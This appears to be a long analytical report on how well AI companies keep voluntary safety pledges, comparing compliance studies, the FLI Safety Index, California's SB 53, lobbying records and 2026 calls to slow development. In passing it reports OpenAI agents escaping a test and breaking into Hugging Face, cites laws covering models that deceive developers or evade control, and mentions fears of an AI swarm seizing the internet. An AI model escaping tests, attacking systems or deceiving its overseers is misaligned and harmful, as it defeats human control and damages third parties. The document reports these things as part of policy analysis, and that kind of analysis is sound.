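A company can score zero in this study even if it kept its promise, because the study counts only what companies have disclosed publicly. Suppose eight of the sixteen companies had a programme against insider threats, but only two of them mentioned it in public. The study would record two successes and fourteen failures, and six of those failures would be wrong. Companies have a good reason to keep some of these details private, since describing how they protect model weights could help thieves.

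A point can also be misleading because it may rest on a company's description of itself. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

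Public documents are much better evidence about promises to publish than about other promises. Only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, promised the public any documents. A company that published no safety evaluation for a model covered by that commitment has broken it, even if it tested the model thoroughly in private. But the commitment covered only models more powerful than those the July 2023 text named as the frontier. The researchers scored each company's flagship model, which was not always more powerful than those, so some of the missing reports may not have been promised.

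### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute judges companies on more than their promises. For the latest edition of its Index, published in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public sources and from a survey that five of the companies answered. Reviewers graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

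The table shows the overall results, two of the six areas, and whether each company had published the safety policy that the Seoul signatories promised.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Seoul promise to publish a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | Published |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | Published |
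| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | Published |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | Not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | Did not sign |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | Published late |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | Not published |

*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, which covered eight companies. Since then, Meta's grade has risen and the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen. Small changes in grade may not reflect changes in conduct, because the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

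According to the reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approach danger thresholds. One reviewer argued that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks generally. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had all published policies with conditions about rivals in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own. Anthropic's rewrite therefore cannot have prompted those policies, though it may have encouraged later changes.

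Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies like itself that release their models' weights. It argued that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine the models. This is a fair objection to indicators that assume a company controls how people use its model. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the safety policy it promised in Seoul, since a company can write one whether its models are open or closed.

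Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. A panel with other views might have given less weight to existential safety, which received the lowest grades. Their shared outlook matters less for factual findings, such as whether a policy exists.

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

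The grades don't measure how well companies keep their commitments. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which no company had promised to do. A company that promised very little could get a failing grade even if it kept every promise.

### Who published a policy after Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments at the summit and four more joined later, according to METR. Twelve of these twenty had published a safety policy by the time of the longer list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six had published nothing comparable: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai.

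The Future of Life Institute found in June 2026 that Mistral and Z.ai still had no safety policy, more than a year after the deadline. They appear to have broken the pledge, unless they can show that it covers none of their models. An earlier version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also listed Nvidia as having no policy, but Nvidia later published one.

Of the five Seoul signatories in the Index that have published a policy, the institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having put most of theirs into practice. It lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs two years after the summit. Anthropic's rating is based on its own answer to the survey. There is no comparable count of companies that have kept the harder Seoul promise to halt work on a model if they could not contain its risks.

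### Promises that held

Companies have kept many commitments, most often those that were cheap or useful to them. Six of the eight White House signatories that make audio or image models received full scores for marking their output. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI received full scores for rewarding outsiders who find flaws, which gives a company cheap help with its security.

OpenAI has published regular reports since February 2024 on how it disrupts malicious uses of its models, naming the groups involved and counting the accounts it banned. Anthropic maintains a public page that lists what it has done on each of its voluntary commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend the page as an example for other companies, though they don't treat it as proof that Anthropic met every commitment.

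Companies may have kept some commitments that outsiders cannot verify. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, to tell one another about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but it did not disclose which companies had shared what.

Promises that are expensive to keep are better evidence of good faith. Outside testing before release can delay a product, and the reviewers for the Index praised OpenAI's external testing as strong. But OpenAI also disclosed that outsiders had finished testing a model only after it had been widely used inside the company. The tests therefore could not protect OpenAI's own staff and systems during that period, though they could still protect the public. In 2026 several companies also delayed or withheld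 models at considerable cost.

### When a policy becomes a legal duty

Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the Seoul pledge in 2024 but warned that it would need formal regulation behind it, Computer Weekly reported. California's SB 53, in force since the beginning of 2026, provides some of that regulation. It requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

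The law also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control of a model that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test meant to provoke it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement of its own to notify any outside body.

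Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, takes three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Outsiders must be able to see what a party does, a competent body must be able to make the party justify its conduct, and that body must be able to impose consequences.

A voluntary policy meets the first condition only as far as the company chooses. SB 53 goes further by requiring companies to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents, with financial penalties for violations. It does less to make companies justify their decisions, because nobody has to approve a company's interpretation of its own framework before a release. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that use AI before they go on sale and can order recalls.

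The largest change under SB 53 may be in who decides what a company's safety commitment means. When OpenAI called its Preparedness Framework ambiguous in February 2026, its critics could only disagree in public. If OpenAI uses that framework to comply with SB 53, a court could reject the company's reading. Gallagher mentions no penalty for any of the cases she describes, though she was writing only a few months after the law took effect.

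Legally requiring companies to follow their own policies also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic published its separate compliance framework just before SB 53 took effect, and Gallagher notes that the framework attaches no binding measures to its risk tiers. The framework's promises are vague enough to be hard to break, and the company's detailed promises remain voluntary.

A fine of $1 million is also small for companies of this size, and the amount alone would not stop one that was in a hurry. Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion in early 2026, according to Gallagher, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes. If releasing a model a week early raised that week's revenue by 1%, the company would gain almost $4 million. A fine could still hurt a company by showing customers, investors and staff that it had broken the law.

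Stricter rules on what a framework must contain would close the gap, but someone would have to write them. Dean Ball, a commentator on AI policy, sees the law's flexibility as a possible strength, because AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write the technical details, but she thinks companies should not write their own either. She points to American accounting, where an expert nonprofit sets the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. AI has no equivalent yet. She argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework today would probably pass it, because the company made the framework easy to satisfy.

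### Did competition cause the failures?

The best evidence that competition weakens commitments comes from Anthropic's own staff. Karnofsky said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, although he doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that competitors were "blazing ahead". Both were explaining a revision that Anthropic had made openly. They had a reason to blame rivals, since that sounds better than blaming cost, but they were also admitting that commercial pressure had influenced a safety policy.

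Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their safety commitments once these became inconvenient. They argued that a developer needs investors and suppliers of computing power to stay at the frontier, and that these backers will not tolerate commitments that reduce returns. By this argument, a company may weaken a promise to satisfy its backers even if no rival has just released anything.

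Gallagher does not connect any of the cases she describes to a particular rival's release, and such a connection would prove little by itself. Suppose a company has three rivals, each of which releases a notable model every six weeks. On any given day, the chance that at least one of them has released something in the previous two weeks is

1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70%.

Most lapses would therefore follow a rival's release even if competition had nothing to do with them.

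Other explanations fit some cases better than competition does. Writing a safety policy takes a few people's time and delays no product, so competition is a poor explanation for xAI's missed deadline. Disorganisation or lack of interest seems likelier, especially as the Index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company. The same reviewers said Mistral's leaders have often played down the dangers of frontier AI, so the company may have published no policy because it sees little need for one. Some of the low scores on the White House commitments probably reflect commitments that made little sense for the signatory, such as securing model weights at a company that mostly doesn't develop models.

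The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is partly technical, because OpenAI's reading depended on a capability it could not reliably measure. But a company under no pressure could have applied the safeguards until it had a good test. Google's week without a new model card could have resulted from haste or from a belief that the old evaluations still applied. Competition is a plausible cause in both cases, but the public record doesn't establish it.

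The White House scores seem to be evidence that competition isn't the main reason companies neglect their commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include the companies competing hardest at the frontier, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten signatories. However, the leading companies also have more money for safety staff and face more scrutiny. The study also measured what companies published, and competition may affect that less than it affects a decision to delay a model. A better test would compare how the same company treats similar models when a rival is close behind and when it has a comfortable lead. Outsiders would need dated records of the company's internal decisions to do this, and none of the commitments requires a company to publish them.

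## Companies' calls for regulation compared with their lobbying

Unlike a voluntary promise, a law also binds a company's rivals. Anthropic blamed the lack of common rules when it weakened its safety policy in 2026, and the heads of other frontier developers have asked for regulation too. The companies' lobbying on actual bills is evidence of how sincere those requests were.

A company applies a double standard if it lobbies for rules that apply to its competitors but not to itself. A company that praises regulation in general and then opposes a particular bill is not necessarily doing this, because the bill would usually have applied to its rivals too.

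### Why a company might want rules

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from something that raises its own costs, as long as it hurts competitors more. Roughly, the company gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost.

Suppose complying with a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year, but 20% for one that sells $100 million. If the small company normally makes a profit of $10 million, it now loses $10 million and closes. The large company might pick up $60 million of the small company's sales and keep half of that as profit, which would leave it $10 million better off after paying for compliance.

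An exemption for companies with sales below $500 million reverses the result. The small company is unaffected, and the large one is $20 million worse off. A large company that wants rules in order to hurt small rivals should therefore oppose such exemptions.

Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", also from 1983, explains how sincere and self-interested people can support the same law. Baptists in the American South wanted liquor stores to close on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers wanted the same thing because it removed their legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also made the bootleggers money.

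An AI company can support regulation for both moral and commercial reasons, which makes it both a "Baptist" and a "bootlegger". Its researchers may fear a catastrophe while its investors hope that regulation will slow competitors down. If a company would profit from a law, that is a reason to read the law carefully, but it doesn't show that the law is bad.

### The record on named bills

The biggest dispute in the United States has been over *pre-emption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies often say they want one national rule instead of different rules in each state. But Congress had not passed a federal AI law by October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, so overriding the state laws could have left developers with hardly any rules.

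The Future of Life Institute compared the companies' positions in July 2025, using mostly press reports and the companies' own letters. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* and The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* describe the plans that several chief executives published in the summer of 2026.

| Company | On regulation in general | On named bills |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman proposes an international forum that uses access to models and markets as leverage | Lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act; opposed SB 1047; supported pre-emption in 2025; backed Illinois audits and a stronger SB 53 in 2026 |
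| Anthropic | Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release | Sought changes to SB 1047, then cautiously supported it; backed SB 53 and Illinois audits; opposed pre-emption in 2025 but drafted a bill with some in 2026 |
| Google | Hassabis proposes a standards body that the industry funds and the government oversees | Lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act; opposed SB 1047; supported pre-emption; has ties to groups that opposed the RAISE Act |
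| Meta | Zuckerberg sees wide access to AI as a safeguard against concentrated power | Sought open-source exemptions from the EU AI Act; opposed SB 1047; supported pre-emption; belongs to groups that opposed the RAISE Act |
| xAI | Musk says he has advocated AI regulation for over 20 years | Musk supported SB 1047; the institute found no position on the EU AI Act or pre-emption |

In Europe, OpenAI argued that general-purpose models should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for a specific use. Google also wanted the rules to apply further down the supply chain. Either approach would have moved much of the burden from a model's developer to its customers. The blogger jeanne-s says OpenAI threatened to leave the European market if the EU did not soften the AI Act. By August 2025, OpenAI had announced that it would sign the code of practice that accompanies the Act.

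California's SB 1047 divided the companies in 2024. The bill covered AI systems that cost more than $100 million to develop, according to McKay in *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill*. Developers would have had to test for catastrophic risks before deployment and be able to shut down a dangerous system. After Anthropic raised concerns and lawmakers softened the bill, Amodei told the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Musk said California should probably pass it, which matched his earlier calls for regulation, and the bill would presumably have applied to xAI. The governor vetoed the bill.

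OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener. It argued that national security and American competitiveness required the federal government to regulate frontier models, and warned that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state officials enforcing the safety protocols that developers would have to write, but not to what the protocols would contain. The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI objected to outside evaluations and incident reporting, but the letter mentions neither.

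OpenAI also named three federal bills it supported. By its own description, one would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, one would widen access to research resources and one would fund AI education. None of these descriptions includes a duty for OpenAI to test a model or hold back a dangerous one. OpenAI asked California to leave the matter to the federal government but did not name a federal bill with requirements like those in SB 1047.

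A year later, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI asked California to treat frontier developers as compliant with state rules if they signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a US agency. OpenAI had already promised to sign the code and had signed an agreement with a US agency, so it would have satisfied California without taking on any new commitments. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, nomadsvagabonds reads the letter as an attack on SB 53, California's bill on safety frameworks, although OpenAI didn't name the bill. The proposal would have given developers credit for signing an agreement, which is easier than keeping one, though OpenAI had a fair point that duplicate paperwork makes nobody safer.

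Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September. It said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. The endorsement was consistent with the company's calls for regulation, though complying was fairly easy for a company that already published a safety policy.

OpenAI came to support SB 53 after its own models escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No disclosure rule in the California law applied to the incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI then asked the state to cover models still in training and make developers monitor them for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another party's security and expose confidential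 information. The definition fits the Hugging Face attack well but seems to exclude a model that sabotages its own developer's safety research. Even so, the new duties would bind OpenAI itself. Willing (2026), in *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy*, adds that OpenAI now favoured "compatible" state laws as a possible basis for a national framework, which was very different from its position on SB 1047.

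In New York, trade groups did most of the visible lobbying against the RAISE Act. The version described in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) would make developers publish safety plans, disclose major incidents and withhold "high-risk models". Tech:NYC, which Meta co-founded, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association urged the governor to veto it. Both groups have ties to Google. A company can oppose a bill through a trade group without putting its own name on the letter. But these groups have many members, so their letters are weaker evidence of Google's or Meta's views than OpenAI's own letter is of its views.

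### The bills of 2026

Some companies supported binding rules in 2026. Before the Illinois legislature passed a bill in May requiring outside safety audits, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). In August, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1119, a bill to protect children who use companion chatbots. The company said the bill built on measures it had already advanced through its products, so supporting it was probably a small sacrifice.

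OpenAI supported SB 3444, a state bill that jeanne-s describes as designed to stop AI labs from being held liable when their systems cause critical harm. Such a bill would remove one of the main reasons for any developer to be careful, but supporting it is not a double standard, because it would protect OpenAI's rivals as well.

A Massachusetts proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic also disagreed with Google and OpenAI about this proposal, even though the heads of all three companies want outsiders to test frontier models before release.

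Anthropic's draft of a federal bill caused the most controversy. Politico reported in October that the company had been showing it to lawmakers. The draft would require developers to test their models, report the results and undergo regular independent evaluation. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to block a model, but only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or badly hurt. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws.

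This was less than Anthropic had asked for in public. Amodei had proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases. The company had also written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could not act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people.

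Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than other labs had, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House that summer. Anthropic's version had better rules on auditors but gave the government much less power to write new rules or shut down a model in an emergency. thezvi, who includes Bullock's fuller comments in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about the government's ability to restrain everyone.

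Anthropic had faced that kind of enforcement in June, when the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock acknowledged that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit powers that a president could abuse against a company he disliked.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) quotes a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. He said the thresholds came from California law and that the bill would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. He also said it left out some ideas that were too new to turn into legislation. The compulsory wait Amodei proposed in November did go further than the draft. Cimino promised to revise the section on pre-emption and said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

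The draft would bind Anthropic, so it isn't a double standard, but it fits poorly with the company's position on pre-emption. Cimino said Congress should override state law on AI safety only if it passes "a very strong federal standard". If Bullock is right, Anthropic offered to give up state laws in exchange for a federal standard weaker than one already before Congress.

### Opposing the wording or opposing the duty

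Companies that fight a bill usually say they support regulation but not that particular bill. jeanne-s calls OpenAI's position unfalsifiable, because every concrete proposal turns out to be the wrong one. A company's conduct can still show whether it objects to how a bill is written or to being bound by any bill.

A company that objects to a bill's drafting should be able to name the clause and suggest better wording, and it should support the bill once lawmakers fix it. Anthropic came close to this on SB 1047, although the changes that made the bill more acceptable also weakened it. OpenAI suggested no new wording, and no amendment could have satisfied it, because it objected to any state regulation of frontier models.

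Preferring federal law is reasonable for a company that works equally hard for a federal law with similar duties. The bills OpenAI named in 2024 do not meet this standard. Its record in 2026 is better. It endorsed the Illinois audits before the Hugging Face attack, so embarrassment over the attack can't fully explain the improvement. Its support for binding state laws counts against the claim that it opposes every rule, and against its own earlier claim that only the federal government should regulate frontier AI.

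A company sacrifices little by supporting a law that requires what it already does. Support for a rule that forced it to change, such as a mandatory delay, would be much stronger evidence that it wants regulation, especially if that support continued when the bill looked likely to pass.

### Lobbying budgets and election money

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Between July and September, Anthropic spent another $2.11 million and OpenAI another $1.53 million, according to filings cited in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Over the nine months, Anthropic spent about 50% more than OpenAI. Google regularly spends more than $3 million in a quarter, according to UA.News's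 *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

These sums don't show which side a company took. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a topic listed in a filing is not enough to show whether the company supported or opposed a particular provision.

Election spending is larger than lobbying spending and easier to interpret. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections. In the 2026 cycle, they put $79 million of AI money into races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of that money came from two opposing networks.

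The AI super PAC Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) traces $100 million to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. The firm is evidently Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders are among the super PAC's main donors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Brockman backed out of giving a further $25 million in September, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. An affiliated group also announced a $10 million advertising campaign for national rules that override state laws.

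Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Anthropic pledged $20 million to it in February 2026. Journalists widely assumed the money would pay for campaign advertisements. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later revealed that Anthropic had barred its use in federal elections, a restriction neither side had disclosed. The misunderstanding probably made Public First look like a stronger opponent than it was. Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026) reported that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports regulation. Public First's side also received millions from undisclosed donors.

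Meta funded separate groups that focused on state races. It put in $65 million and later took back $25 million, according to a journalist's post that thezvi quotes.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the combined figure slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did little for opponents of regulation. Other legislators may still have noticed that Bores was targeted and lost after co-writing a safety law.

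OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that they are independent of these networks. Brockman's donations are his own and don't by themselves show what OpenAI wants. But OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future, which makes OpenAI's claim of independence less convincing. Anthropic's $20 million came from the company itself, so it is direct evidence that Anthropic is willing to spend money to get the rules it asks for.

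Leading the Future has supported at least one politician who wants federal safety rules. It backed Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. But the network announced its support before the bill existed, so it may not have known what he would propose.

The spending seems to have achieved little. Sledge calculated a week before the vote that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost, and Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges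 that this broke disclosure rules.

### Are safety rules aimed at cheaper models?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want safety rules as protection from *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Many of the best are Chinese, and they cost less to use than closed American models. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that these models were about four months behind. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning US policymakers about them.

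Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of the industry's calls for a slowdown "very suspicious". She thinks the companies are worried about both safety and their business, which would make them both the bootleggers and the Baptists in Yandle's theory. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many of the safety concerns are genuine, but warns against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". According to The Next Web, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to handle a heavy certification process, while start-ups do not.

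The companies' best reply is that they have supported exemptions for small developers. Anthropic's framework for federal law would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). OpenAI asked California to exempt smaller developers in the same letter that sought easier terms for OpenAI. A company trying to drive out start-ups with compliance costs would not ask for such exemptions. The Illinois audits and Anthropic's proposal would also impose duties on the companies that supported them.

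State safety laws would do little to hinder Chinese companies. OpenAI told Newsom that these companies were unlikely to obey such laws and would benefit if inconsistent rules burdened their American competitors.

The exemptions do less for large open-weight developers. If a judge orders a company to suspend a model, the company can switch it off on its own servers but can't recall copies people have already downloaded. The same rule may therefore be much harsher for open-weight developers, even if nobody intended that. Downloadable models do pose a real danger, because users can remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. Whether that justifies stricter treatment depends on what the model can do, so a rule based on tested capabilities is easier to defend than one based on how a company releases its models.

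The critics have a stronger case against demands that would place almost no burden on the companies making them. Amodei wants mandatory safety testing, which would bind Anthropic, but also tighter controls on chips and distillation, which would mainly hurt Chinese competitors. He has not called for a blanket ban on open weights, and OpenAI, along with Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed a letter in July supporting open-weight models.

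The campaign against distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, is open to a charge of hypocrisy because AI companies also train on other people's work. In 2025, Anthropic argued in a US court that its use of authors' books was fair use, and the judge agreed about the training but not about the pirated copies it had kept. OpenAI lobbied on copyright in the third quarter of 2026. Opening thousands of fake accounts to extract a competitor's answers is different from reading a book, so a company that objects only to the fake accounts can consistently defend training on books it has bought. But many authors never agreed to the use of their work either. A company applies a double standard if it claims the right to learn from anything it can lawfully obtain but would forbid rivals to learn from outputs they obtained just as lawfully.

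## Calls for a shared slowdown compared with what the callers did

Some of the people who lobby over particular bills have also asked the whole industry to slow down. The first such request to attract wide attention was an open letter the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers, and they asked governments to impose one if the developers didn't act quickly.

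Elon Musk signed the letter within weeks of registering xAI as a company in Nevada. No leading developer paused, and no government required them to. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4.

Musk did not break the rule he had asked others to follow. xAI released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023, after the six months had passed, and by the company's own account it was weaker than GPT-4. But Musk had little to lose from a pause on the most advanced models. As a newcomer with no model, he would have gained six months to catch up, so his signature is weak evidence of what he would have done in the lead.

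In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them in the extra time. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a consistent reason for requesting a slowdown in 2026 and not before, although by then Anthropic was also one of the leaders and had a position to protect.

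### What the statements of 2026 asked and promised

In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI workers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter, according to a Bloomberg headline listed in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. They asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Endorsing it didn't require either company to change anything, since the signatories were asking for government support and not asking their employers to slow down.

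Amodei went further on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits *embedded evaluators*, independent assessors who work inside the company with access close to that of an employee.
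2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, letting in embedded evaluators, regardless of what its rivals did. Embedded evaluators make it easier to check a promise to slow down, but Anthropic could have let them in and continued to train models as fast as before.

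Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. In a longer post two days later, he said OpenAI now prepares a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before major training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* also quotes him as writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". After that statement, OpenAI would find it hard to excuse a careless release by pointing to a rival.

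The news agency ANI reported that Musk posted "Dario is right". The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists his company, by then called SpaceXAI, and Demis Hassabis's Google DeepMind as supporters of a slowdown, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump as opponents. Expressing support does not commit a company to slowing down. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary but said that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If that was the real reason, he held back his own company's model without asking other companies to do the same.

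The supporters agreed less than they appeared to because they meant different things by "pacing". The AI Futures Project uses it to mean controlling when AI above a specified capability level may be developed in a given country. Amodei meant that companies should take adequate time to make models safe and that outsiders should confirm it. Altman meant moving more slowly than would otherwise be possible, without stopping. Only the AI Futures Project's definition includes a capability level that an outsider could use to decide whether someone had moved too early.

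On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published one of their own within hours. Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises its five parts:

- Companies assess risks before they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
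- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit the models, and the authorities can block those that pose unacceptable risks.
- Every company covered by the law admits embedded evaluators.
- Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
- Safety and security standards rise with a model's capabilities.

Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. These limits could rise as safeguards improve. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and asked other leading developers to make the same commitment, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

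They suggested basing the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N pieces of text that actually came next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. But the result depends on how a developer divides text into pieces. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single piece, so its perplexity is 16. The other splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4.

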